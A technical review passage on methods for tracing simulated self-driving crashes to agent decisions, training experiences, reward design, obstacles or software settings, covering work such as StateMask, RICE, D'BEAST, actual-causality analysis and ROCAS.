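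The learning method determines which numbers are available. Q-learning produces a value for every action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for driving agents, produces action probabilities and usually a single value for the state, so the analyst can't look up the value of braking if the agent did not brake. A PPO training record, as Rachum and colleagues describe it, contains the state, action, reward, logarithm of the action's probability, state value and estimated advantage. The logarithm shows whether a fatal swerve was typical of the agent in that state. It is −0.1 for an action with a 90% probability and −3.9 for one with a 2% probability.

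Developers can also log the network's internal memory and each component of the reward. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) records both at every step, along with movements and decisions, for agents that look for food and water in a simulated world with predators. For a driving agent, separate reward components would show how much reward the agent was getting for speed in the seconds before a crash.

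### What a small gap between two values means

If an agent values braking at 4.00 and continuing at 4.01, the choice may have made almost no difference, or the agent may not have learned the difference. An analyst can't tell which from the two values, because both are estimates and may be wrong, especially in situations the agent rarely met in training.

Even correct values can show no gap between braking and continuing at a decision that mattered. If only crashes affect the return, the two actions have equal value for the agent in the 25 m/s example, because it will crash whether or not it brakes for one step. They are also equal for an agent that always brakes in time, until the last moment when braking can prevent a crash. The gap is large only where a single action changes the outcome, given how the agent will drive afterwards.

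A large gap in favour of the fatal action is more informative, since it rules out a near tie or a random draw as the cause of the crash. It doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong, because a value is an average over many possible continuations and the crash may have been the one bad outcome in a hundred. To test the estimate, the analyst can collect the logged steps with a similar value and compare that value with the average return that followed.

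Near ties between the highest action values can be very common. Irfan and colleagues' Q-learning agent in CARLA had a median gap of 0.009 between its two highest action values on its full driving task. The agent earns one point per metre of progress, so in half of its choices the gap was smaller than the reward for driving nine millimetres.

### Replacing actions with random ones

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, argue that value functions are a poor guide to which steps mattered, because they tend to give similar values to consecutive states. Their method measures importance by experiment instead. A second neural network, the mask, receives each state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the agent acts as usual, and if it outputs 1, the program replaces the agent's action with a random one. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

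|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|,

where η is the expected return. The mask must also replace at least a set share of the actions, since otherwise it could reach a difference of zero by replacing none. The importance of a step is the probability that the mask leaves it alone. In the video game Pong, for example, the mask can replace the agent's moves while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

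To check the result, the researchers take the most important stretch of a game, make the agent act at random there, and let it finish normally. If the stretch really was important, the return should change a lot. The later paper Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, gives the score as

log(d / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the average change in return, d_max the largest possible change, l the length of the stretch and L the length of the whole episode. A stretch that covers 10% of an episode and causes half of the largest possible change scores log 5, or about 1.6. One that causes only 10% of that change scores zero. StateMask scored higher than three earlier methods in all ten games tested, none of which involved driving.

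Random actions are a poor substitute for braking, however. The seven accelerations in GPUDrive average zero, so short random bursts of braking and accelerating mostly cancel out. In the 25 m/s example, the mask could replace every action with a random one and the agent would still almost certainly hit the car ahead. Every step would therefore seem unimportant, although steady braking at 4 m/s² from two seconds would have prevented the crash.

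RICE simplifies the objective by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than the agent's own. Under that assumption the masked agent can't outperform the original, so the program can maximise the masked agent's return plus a small bonus for each replaced action. This shortened training by an average of 16.8%, with similar scores on the test above. But the assumption fails at the steps a crash analyst is looking for. If an agent swerves into a car beside it, a random steering action would usually have been better. A mask that maximises return will therefore replace the swerve, which marks the agent's worst decision as unimportant. The original objective penalises any change in return, including a rise, so it discourages replacing the swerve. Cheng and colleagues found that the original objective gave more faithful explanations than plain maximisation for poorly trained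 agents.

RICE does include a driving test, in the MetaDrive simulator. The researchers used the important steps as starting points for further training, and measured the agent's reward afterwards:

| Further training | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| None | 10.30 |
| Ordinary PPO training | 13.37 |
| Only from important steps | 7.62 |
| RICE, from randomly chosen steps and normal starts | 11.72 |
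| RICE, with steps chosen by StateMask | 16.28 |
| RICE, with steps chosen by its own mask | 17.03 |

The choice of steps matters, since random ones give much less improvement. Starting only from important steps made the agent worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. The results show that important steps are useful for training, but they don't show that the agent made a mistake at each one. A step can be important because the agent did the right thing there, and RICE notes that restarting from such a step teaches the agent little.

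*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the method to several agents and changes how it replaces an agent's action. It picks at random from feasible actions, such as braking or changing lanes, that would not cause a collision. This avoids blaming a step merely because a random action there would have been reckless. But once a crash is unavoidable, no action meets this condition, so the method would need another rule for the last part of a crash log.

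All these methods need a simulator to try the random actions in. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training one network to predict the return from a video and another to find the few frames that are enough for the prediction, without needing the actions or the policy. For a crash, though, the most predictive frames may be those that show the impact, which the analyst has already found. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) looks for the smallest change to the observed scene that would make a highway agent choose differently. This explains the choice but not its effect on the crash.

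### A planner in the last second before a crash

Some agents combine a learned policy with a conventional planner. A log of how much each contributed seems to show directly which of them failed. Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, trained such an agent for an intersection without traffic lights and for a roundabout, both simulated in SUMO. At every step, the learned policy proposes one acceleration and a cautious planner proposes another. A further network estimates how soon it would be best to carry out the policy's proposal. The car then executes

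β × (policy's action) + (1 − β) × (planner's action),

where β is 1 if the best time is now and falls quickly towards zero if it is later. The table shows the planner's average weight, 1 − β.

| | All time steps | Last 3 seconds before a collision | One second before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 49.5% | 65.7% | 85.9% |
| Roundabout | 66.3% | 83.9% | 87.2% |

The planner may have caused the crashes, since it was mostly in control when they happened. But the agent may have switched to the planner because it was already in danger that the planner had not created. Li and colleagues attribute a large share of the collisions to planner errors, and they also take the rising weights as a sign that the agent turns to the cautious option when risk increases.

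Two reported failures support the first reading. At the intersection, another car was waiting at the stop line. The planner assumes that other vehicles keep their present speed, so it held its own speed, forecasting that the car would stay still. When the car suddenly set off, the weight shifted towards the planner, but the planner did not brake at once because of its wrong forecast and its preference for smooth paths. At the roundabout, the planner failed to predict a conflict with a car travelling almost parallel to the agent. In both cases, the evidence against the planner comes from the action it proposed rather than from its weight.

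To decide between the readings, an analyst needs to compare the planner's weight in crashes with its weight in near misses. If it also rises to about 86% in near misses, the rise is merely a sign of danger. The analyst should also compare the actions the policy and the planner proposed at each step. If the policy proposed braking and the planner did not, the planner's weight made the outcome worse. If both proposed the same acceleration, the weight made no difference.

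The last-second figure is the weakest evidence of the three in each row, because by then the crash may have been unavoidable for either component. The agent can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so if it starts braking only one second before impact, it can't avoid a stationary obstacle by braking at closing speeds above 6 m/s.

When tested alone, the planner completed 89.6% of drives at the intersection, compared with 88.1% for the combined agent, a difference within the variation between test rounds. Since the planner does just as well there without the policy, it seems unlikely to be responsible for most of the failures. At the roundabout, the planner alone completed only 79.7%, compared with 91.2% for the combined agent, so the first reading is more plausible there.

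### Replaying the training log

The values and weights show what the agent preferred at the time of the crash, but not how it came to prefer it. *D'BEAST*, published by Irfan and colleagues in November 2026, traces preferences back to individual moments in training. The tracing is exact because the agent is *tabular*, meaning that it stores a value for each of nine actions in each situation in a table. Seven coarse features define a situation, including speed, position in the lane, and the type and distance of an object ahead. The agent drives a 232-metre loop in CARLA with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian, and makes five decisions a second.

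After each decision in training, the program updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If the drive ends at that step, the program omits the γ term. The step size α is n^(−0.6), where n is the number of updates to that entry so far, including the current one. The first update therefore replaces the initial value, the tenth moves the entry 25% of the way to its new target, and the hundredth moves it 6%.

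The researchers logged every update, so they could start from the same initial table, repeat the updates in the same order, and obtain exactly the same agent. They could also change some updates and see what agent would have resulted. They call an update a bad experience if the agent collided, left the road or committed a minor hazard, such as touching the edge of the lane or passing too close to an object. They compared three versions of the training:

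- FULL repeats every update.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their penalties. Leaving the road still ends the drive, but the agent no longer loses 100 points for it.

The agent learned in six stages, each starting from the table learned in the previous one. The table below shows, for each stage, how many of 40 test drives reached the goal when the researchers altered only that stage's bad experiences. For the full task, they altered only the bad experiences from the last 1,200 episodes.

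| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the agent reached the goal in 33 of 40 drives with its bad experiences. It never reached the goal when either those experiences or their penalties were left out. In three of the stages, the bad experiences made almost no difference.

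In the loop and pedestrian stages, keeping the bad experiences without their penalties was worse than deleting them. A manoeuvre that touches the edge of the lane also earns points for progress, so without the penalty the agent learns only that the manoeuvre is rewarded. Deleting an experience can also do harm, by leaving an action at an initial value that is too high. The researchers also tested CliffWalking, a small grid problem. Under SKIP, the value of stepping off the cliff stayed at 0, compared with −109.17 under FULL, and the agent kept falling off until time ran out.

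Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates in the last part of training. Irfan and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the same number of ordinary updates, so some of the effect they found may come from the number of updates removed rather than their content. This objection is weaker for NEUTRALIZE, which keeps every update and changes only the rewards.

### One departure from the road in episode 435

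The researchers then looked for the experiences behind single decisions. In 143 cases, FULL reached the goal and one of the altered agents failed from the same start. In 140 of these, the search described earlier found a late decision at which FULL would have acted differently. Removing repetitions left 47 decisions. For each, the researchers looked for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation would change FULL's choice.

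They found such a group for all 47 decisions, and in 46 cases FULL then chose the same action as the failing agent. For 25 decisions, a single bad experience was enough. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts that had ended badly, with the same action in the same situation. In another 15, the bad experiences occurred in the situation the action led to.

In example E, FULL chose to steer left and brake, while the failing agent drove straight on with the throttle open and left the road. FULL had tried driving straight on with the throttle open in the same situation in training episode 435 and had also left the road, which lowered that action's value from 41.65 to 32.53.

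| Treatment of experience E | Value of left + brake minus value of straight + throttle |
|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
| Kept without the penalty | 0.48 |
| Skipped | −1.49 |

Without this one experience, the agent would have chosen to drive straight. The penalty accounts for 5.66 points of the difference, and the remaining 1.97 come from the rest of the reward and the end of the drive. If the developers had ended the drive without a penalty, the agent would still have made the right choice by a narrow margin.

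Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed a decision, as expected with a table, where each update directly changes only one entry. Removing ordinary experiences of the failing agent's action in the same situation was a harder test. It changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so bad experiences are not always the whole explanation.

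When FULL took over from the failing agent in the test described earlier, it reached the goal in three of nine drives. The researchers then removed the explaining experiences from FULL's training and repeated the test. This time FULL failed in all nine drives, with the same type of failure after the same number of steps, so its three earlier successes depended on those experiences.

For a crash analyst, the main limitation is that the method explains why the trained agent *avoided* a failure. The study does not examine the seven full-task drives in which FULL failed. Irfan and colleagues point out that a developer could choose any alternative action and run the same search. However, the search covers only bad experiences, and an agent may have learned a fatal action from good ones, such as getting safely through a hundred narrow gaps.

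The small explaining groups may also partly reflect the near ties in the agent's values, because a small change in value can reverse them. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties, which the program settled by the order of the actions, and in five the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose. The seven features can give different physical situations the same table entry, so an "earlier attempt in the same situation" may have taken place in quite different physical circumstances. The researchers trained each stage only once. Their replay keeps the recorded experiences fixed, whereas an agent actually trained without penalties would have driven differently and collected different experiences.

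### Training records of neural networks

Exact replay of this kind works only for a table. In a neural network, every update changes numbers that the agent uses in many situations, so researchers estimate the influence of an experience instead. Rachum and colleagues describe a method by Hu and colleagues (2025) for agents trained with PPO. For each training record z, it calculates

I(z) = ⟨∇f, ∇L(z)⟩,

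where f is the logarithm of the probability of the action to be explained, L(z) is the training objective for that record, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a change to the network's numbers raises each quantity fastest. If the product is positive, learning from the record made the action more likely.

The estimate covers only one round of training. An early crash may make the agent avoid overtaking, so that it never learns to overtake safely, and the method does not count such later effects. Hu and colleagues say that the method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation", so it can't show what the agent would have done without the experience. The formula also assumes a simpler network update than PPO programs normally use. An analyst can use the scores to find records worth examining, but they are much weaker evidence than the replay of example E.

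### When speed pays more than crashes cost

Sometimes the training history points to the reward rather than to any one experience. Rachum and colleagues trained a PPO agent in HighJax, their version of highway-env. This is the agent mentioned earlier that began to drive faster and crash more as training went on. Its reward at each step is

r = −1 (if it collides) + 0.4 × speed score + 0.1 × lane score.

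The speed score rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, and the lane score from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. Driving at 30 m/s instead of 20 m/s for two and a half steps therefore adds as much reward as a collision subtracts. The next table gives the total reward for a 40-step drive in the rightmost lane, assuming that a crash ends the drive and that later rewards count in full.

| Drive | Total reward |
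|---|---|
| 20 m/s, no crash | 4 |
| 30 m/s, crash at step 10 | 4 |
| 30 m/s, crash at step 20 | 9 |
| 30 m/s, no crash | 20 |

An agent that drove at 30 m/s and crashed halfway through every drive would earn more than twice as much reward as one that always drove safely at 20 m/s. But in the training run, the share of drives without a crash rose from 4% to 85% before the agent began to speed up.

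Rachum and colleagues also propose a way to follow such a change without running the simulator. They chose six observations in which steering left, steering right or accelerating had led to a crash two steps later, and calculated the average probability that the policy gives to those actions. An analyst could do the same for a single crash by entering the logged observation into versions of the policy saved during training. If the action that led to the crash became likely only when the agent began to speed up, this would support an explanation based on the reward. The result should be treated with some caution, because a policy's action probabilities can be arbitrary in situations that it had rarely encountered by that point in training.

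### The agent's error or the designer's?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

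Their second test asks how much risk a reward function accepts. They calculate the probability p of a successful drive at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

The paper uses p to calculate how far the car would have to drive per crash for driving to be worthwhile. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving for an agent that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

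The same calculation works for newer agents. The reward of Cornelisse and colleagues gives 1 for success, −0.75 for a collision and 0 for staying still. If a collision ended the drive, this reward would pass the first test, because colliding would rank below staying still. But p would be 0.75/1.75, or 43%, so driving would be worthwhile even for an agent that crashed in more than half its drives. The reward of Irfan and colleagues fails the first test. An agent that leaves the road halfway round the loop gets about 116 points for progress and a penalty of 100. Even if it took 300 decisions to get there and lost 0.1 points for each, its total would be about −14, apart from any minor penalties, whereas an agent that stood still for all 600 decisions would lose at least 60.

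Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves, so that an unskilled agent doesn't learn to stay still. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may be a poor guide to how much risk its designers would accept if asked.

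An analyst can separate the two kinds of error by comparing the return of the logged drive with the return of the same drive changed just enough to avoid the crash. Knox and colleagues recommend this comparison for finding loopholes in a reward. If the drive with the crash has the higher return, the reward is flawed. If it has the lower return, the agent failed to maximise its reward, perhaps because it had too little training or could not observe the danger.

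One crash can involve both errors. With the HighJax reward and one decision a second, the agent in the 25 m/s example earns 0.2 for speed in the last second and loses 1 for the collision, whereas braking would earn it about zero. Failing to brake was a mistake even by the agent's own reward, but driving fast was not, because that reward makes speed worth a considerable risk of crashing.

The calculation requires the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending a drive and the length of a time step. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail gave all four, and they had to ask the other nine research teams for the missing information.

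## What does rerunning a crash with something changed show?

An analyst who suspects that a particular decision, vehicle or setting caused a crash can change it in the simulator and run the crash again. If the crash no longer happens, what they changed looks like a cause. Such a counterfactual rerun includes the agent's later behaviour as well as the physics, which a calculation from the log can't do. But the result is evidence of a cause only if the agent would have crashed again in an unchanged rerun.

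### Does the unchanged run crash again?

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for games, where speed matters more than exact repetition. A computer may carry out parallel tasks in a different order each time, and rounding errors then add up differently. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. They sent cars and pedestrians along scripted paths at a T-junction, with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds, and repeated each scene 1,000 times. Other programs used up to 95% of the computer's capacity. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats at every moment. The table gives the largest value for each scene.

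| Scene | All data | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Chance and colleagues accept a deviation of 1 cm, and CARLA met that standard in every scene only under the conditions in the last column. An analyst with a lightly loaded computer can therefore repeat the approach to a first contact almost exactly, but not a later crash caused by that contact. Unreal Engine's options for making runs more repeatable made no significant difference.

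The standard deviation can be small even when a few runs differ widely from the rest. In earlier tests by the same researchers, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and the other three were off by more than 10 cm. If three runs in 1,000 are off by 18 cm and the rest coincide, the standard deviation is still just under 1 cm.

Runs with a learned agent may vary more than these results suggest. The scripted cars steered towards points 10 cm apart, which kept bringing them back to the same path. A learned agent reacts to what it observes, so a shift of a centimetre could change which of two closely rated actions it chooses, and the runs would then diverge. The tests also used an old version of CARLA (0.9.6), and later versions may behave differently.

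When driving software is in the loop, a rerun can even change whether a test passes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study by Amini and colleagues of several driving-test configurations, in some of which up to 74% of the tests passed on one run and failed on another.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) counts a failure only if it recurs in all five reruns in a simulator that was not used to find it. The paper tested three lane-keeping systems, none of them trained by reinforcement learning. When the search for failures used two simulators at once, 70% of the failures met this criterion, compared with 47% when it used one. Part of the gap arises because a failure found with one simulator had to recur in two others, while a failure found with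 two had to recur in only one.

If the agent chooses its actions at random, the analyst has to restore the random seed as well as the scene. Even then, chance events may not stay the same once something is changed. If all the vehicles draw random numbers from one shared sequence, removing a vehicle changes which numbers the others get, so they may drive differently for reasons unrelated to the space it left.

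### How many reruns a claim needs

An exception that occurs in three runs out of 1,000 is easy to miss. There is a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) of seeing none in 100 repeats, and it takes about 1,000 repeats to reduce that chance to 5%. Sorokin and colleagues use a standard of five failures in five reruns, but a failure that recurs in only 60% of runs would still meet it 8% of the time.

Fewer repeats may be enough to show that a change made a difference. Suppose an analyst takes the earlier agent, which usually brakes at 2 seconds and seldom at any other time, restores the scene at one of its decisions, makes it brake, and sees no crash. The agent might have avoided the crash anyway. If a share p of the unchanged runs crash and the change has no effect, the chance of n crash-free runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many runs bring this chance below 5%.

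| Decision changed to braking | Crashes if unchanged (p) | Crash-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.1% | 36 |
| 1 s | 9% | 32 |
| 2 s | 90% | 2 |
| 3 s | 100% | 1 |

The analyst also has to estimate p, which takes more runs when crashes are rare. Estimating a p of 8.1% to within three percentage points takes about 320 unchanged runs.

More reruns are needed if the change makes the crash rarer without preventing it. For example, if there are 12 crashes in 20 unchanged runs and five in 20 changed runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 5% of the time. The risk of a false result also grows with the number of changes tested. If an analyst tests 100 changes that have no effect and accepts a 5% chance of error each time, up to five of them will look like causes on average.

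### Shortening a crash that does not always recur

A long drive is easier to study after the analyst removes the parts that were not needed to cause the crash. *Delta debugging*, a method from software testing, removes parts of a failing test and restores any whose removal stops the failure. It finishes when removing any single remaining part would make the failure disappear. The original method runs each reduced test only once, so if the agent avoids the crash by chance, the method can keep parts that did not matter.

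Valle and colleagues published a version for tests whose outcomes vary between runs in July 2026. Their program runs the original test several times, groups the failures by similarity and normally selects the most common group. It accepts a shorter test only if repeated runs produce the same kind of failure often enough and with similar measurements. A faster variant accepts removals provisionally, checks them later and goes back if a check fails. Another variant also looks for stable moments in the recording where the shorter test could start.

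In the paper's example, a small rover leaves its circuit at the 17th of 20 recorded positions. The program discards the later positions and restarts the rover from the 9th, then from the 13th, and the rover leaves the circuit both times. It stays on the circuit when restarted from the 15th, so the program selects the 14th. Restarting a car in the middle of a drive would also require restoring its speed and the agent's internal memory, if it has one.

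The researchers tested the method on a lift system, the rover and a robot arm, but not on cars. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, and the researchers take this as a sign that the method isolates the conditions that cause the failure.

A crash may recur more reliably when the rerun starts later because the agent has less chance to avoid it. The agent in the table above crashes in 7.3% of runs that start at 0 seconds and in 90% of runs that start at 3 seconds with the agent still not braking. After 3.06 seconds it is too late to brake, so runs that start later always end in a crash. The shortest and most reliable test may therefore contain no decision that mattered. To avoid this, the analyst should start the run no later than the last decision that could have prevented the crash.

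### But-for causes, preemption and overdetermination

If a car cuts in front of an agent and the agent hits it, removing that car from the simulation prevents the crash. The car is a *but-for cause* because the crash would not have happened without it. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) attribute this definition to the philosopher David Lewis and describe two situations it handles badly.

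In *preemption*, one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suppose an agent that never brakes comes up behind a slow van, with a slow lorry just ahead of the van. The agent hits the van. If the analyst removes the van, the agent hits the lorry instead. The agent crashes either way, so by the but-for test the van did not cause the crash.

In *overdetermination*, two causes act together and either would have been enough on its own. Suppose two parked vans hide a pedestrian from the agent until it is too late to stop, and either van alone would have done the same. Removing only one van doesn't prevent the crash, so by the but-for test neither van contributed to it.

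Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of *actual causality* lets the analyst hold some facts of the real drive fixed while changing others. The agent did not hit the lorry in the real drive. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the van, there is no crash, so the van is a cause. In the parked-van example, the analyst can remove both vans at once. The pedestrian then becomes visible in time, so each van is part of a cause.

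Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of how much each factor matters, called its *degree of responsibility*. It is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of changes that includes that factor and prevents the crash. The car that cut in has a responsibility of 1, each parked van has 1/2, and a tree that made no difference has 0. The values need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of blame. If a crash required both a car cutting in and a lorry blocking the escape lane, removing either would have prevented it, so each has a responsibility of 1.

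### Which obstacles were enough?

In June 2026, Elimelech and colleagues applied the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with round obstacles. Each obstacle can be present or removed, but the shape of the track stays the same. An explanation is a set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed, but no longer does if any obstacle in the set is removed too.

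Only obstacles that the car's laser scanner detected can be part of an explanation. An obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have influenced the steering if the car never got close enough to detect it. Undetected obstacles still matter in the reruns, because the car may take a different path when an obstacle is removed and then encounter them.

The researchers also had to define when two crashes are the same. If any crash counted, the explanation could describe the wrong accident. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different place. If the paths had to match exactly, the slightest deviation would make it a new crash and no smaller set would qualify. They therefore treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. This also solves the problem of the van and the lorry, since hitting the lorry is a different crash. But the rule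 is coarse because it ignores the speed and angle of impact.

Trying every combination of k detected obstacles takes 2ᵏ runs. To save runs, the researchers first remove obstacles at random and estimate each obstacle's responsibility from which removals change the crash. They then add the obstacles back in order of estimated responsibility until the original crash recurs, and search only that set for a smaller explanation. They tested this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians.

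| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Runs, all combinations | Runs, 100 random samples | Runs, 200 samples | Runs, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With six obstacles, trying everything takes the fewest runs. With 15, ranking them using 200 samples cuts the number of runs by about two-thirds, from 1,152 to 399. With only 100 samples, the ranking is too rough, so the program collects about nine obstacles before the crash recurs and then has to search all their combinations. With 200 samples, skipping that final search would cut the total to about 207 runs, but the explanation would contain seven or eight obstacles instead of three.

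One different crash could have changed the median of 1,152 runs substantially. Searching all combinations always takes a power-of-two number of runs, so with eight crashes the median must be the midpoint between one that took 256 runs and another that took 2,048. The counts also include only one run per combination, because the paper assumes that runs repeat exactly. If each combination needed four repeats, 399 runs would become about 1,600.

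### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is too drastic a change to show how close the car came to getting through. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, October 2026) extended the method to obstacles that can move. An obstacle's responsibility is now 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that prevents the original crash.

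In one example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so the on/off method gives all five a responsibility of 1. The new method gives three of them 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. A value of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11 in the paper's units, and 0.36 to a change of about 1.8. The three obstacles with the highest values are enough to reproduce the crash without the other two.

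Removing either of the two obstacles with the lowest values alone prevents the crash, so each is a but-for cause. Yet the crash still happens when only the top three obstacles remain. Obstacles interact through the path the car takes, so their effects do not simply add up. A list of changes that would have prevented a crash can therefore differ from a list of what was enough to produce it. Elimelech and colleagues computed only the second kind of list, and they suggest that the first may explain failures better.

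Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 crashes, 100 on each of 15 types of track in the simulators LiteRacer and MetaDrive. The car had detected all 10 to 14 obstacles, so trying every combination would take 1,024 to 16,384 runs. The ranking by distance consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the on/off ranking, often far fewer.

A crash can have several explanations, so the researchers also measured how early each ranking had listed all the obstacles in each explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle number, and the scores were equal to two decimal places in the remaining one. On a short, narrow, winding track with 12 obstacles, the distance ranking raised the score from 0.10 to 0.45. The highest score in any combination was 0.46. A perfect ranking would score about 0.75 for a crash with a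 single explanation made up of three of 12 obstacles, so there is still considerable room for improvement.

### From obstacles to decisions

Both papers explain a crash by the obstacles on the track. A better driver might have got past the same obstacles, so these explanations do not identify the steering or braking command that went wrong. Neither paper says whether the networks were trained by reinforcement learning. The obstacles are also stationary, whereas removing a car from traffic could change how the drivers around it behave. A simulation will not show this effect if its traffic does not respond.

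The definitions also apply to decisions, although the result depends on what the agent does next. In the 25 m/s example, suppose the analyst changes one of the agent's four decisions to braking at 8 m/s² for one second, after which the agent goes back to holding its speed. The closing speed falls from 15 to 7 m/s, and the agent still hits the car, though later. Changing any two decisions prevents the crash, so each of the four has a responsibility of 1/2. If the agent instead kept braking once it started, changing any one decision would prevent the crash, and each would have a responsibility of 1.

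Neither result identifies a single moment to correct. The distance-based measure does, if d is the braking needed in m/s² and the agent keeps braking. At 0 seconds, d is 1.9 and the responsibility is 0.35. The later decisions get 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12, so the measure assigns the most responsibility to the earliest decision rather than to the last one at which the crash was avoidable.

### Tracing a crash to a module or a setting

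Analysts of modular driving software can examine the program as well as the scene. *ACAV* does this without any reruns. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reruns the accident, changing first the surroundings and then the software's settings. Both studies used Apollo 7.0, and *ROCAS* also used LAV, an open-source driving system from a research group.

| | *ACAV* | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
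| What it changes | Nothing | The surroundings, then the settings |
| What counts as a cause | One of five kinds of error by the software or the car | An object and a setting, where changing either prevents the accident |
| Result | Causes in 103 of 110 recordings | A setting for 10 of 12 types of accident |
| What it cannot identify | Any other kind of error | Missing features, or faults inside a neural network |

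For each frame, *ACAV* compares Apollo's predictions of the other vehicles' movements with their actual movements. It then checks in a fixed order whether Apollo ignored a vehicle, mispredicted its path, chose an unsafe manoeuvre or planned an unsafe speed, and whether the car failed to follow the plan. Any of these errors before a crash is a plausible cause, but the crash might have happened without it.

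The program's most frequent finding was loss of control, such as skidding, which it listed in all 103 recordings for which it found a cause. The researchers point out that all the accidents happened in rain or snow. A factor present in every crash can't explain why these drives ended in an accident and others did not. The researchers' test generator had also produced 1,129 drives without an accident, which would have allowed a comparison.

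The test with planted faults has a similar weakness. *ACAV* counts an answer as correct if the longest-lasting error matches the planted fault, but a brief error can matter more than a long one. Some of the 1,206 crashes may also have happened without the fault, since unmodified Apollo had crashed in 131 of 1,260 earlier tests. Rerunning each crash without the planted fault would have shown which ones depended on it.

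Feng and colleagues make this kind of check. Their program replays the accident and adjusts nearby objects, for example by moving another car or changing its speed, until the accident no longer happens. The object it had to adjust is the trigger. The program then compares the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module that deviated first. Finally, it restores the original scene and changes that module's settings until the accident again no longer happens. The self-driving car's movements before the accident must stay almost the same, because otherwise a car that never set off would count as a solution.

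Finding the module first makes the search for the responsible setting manageable. Apollo has 1,114 settings, but none of its four main modules has more than 222. When the program searched all 1,114, it found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

The researchers applied the method to 144 accidents, which included sudden unnecessary stops as well as collisions. In one type of accident, Apollo treated a car moving at 0.98 m/s as stationary because its cut-off was 0.99 m/s. Raising the car's speed to 1.2 m/s prevented the collision, and so did lowering the cut-off to 0.50 m/s. This is convincing evidence that the cut-off caused the collision, because both changes put the car's speed above it.

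In another type of accident, LAV stopped suddenly because it had responded to the wrong traffic light. LAV brakes when a neural network estimates a probability above 10% that it should stop, and the program prevented the accident by raising this cut-off to 90%. The network still misreads the scene, and the car might now fail to stop at a real red light. Changing a setting can therefore prevent an accident even if that setting was not what was wrong. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 further drives and found higher success rates, but these drives were slight variations of the original accidents, so the results are weak evidence of performance in ordinary traffic.

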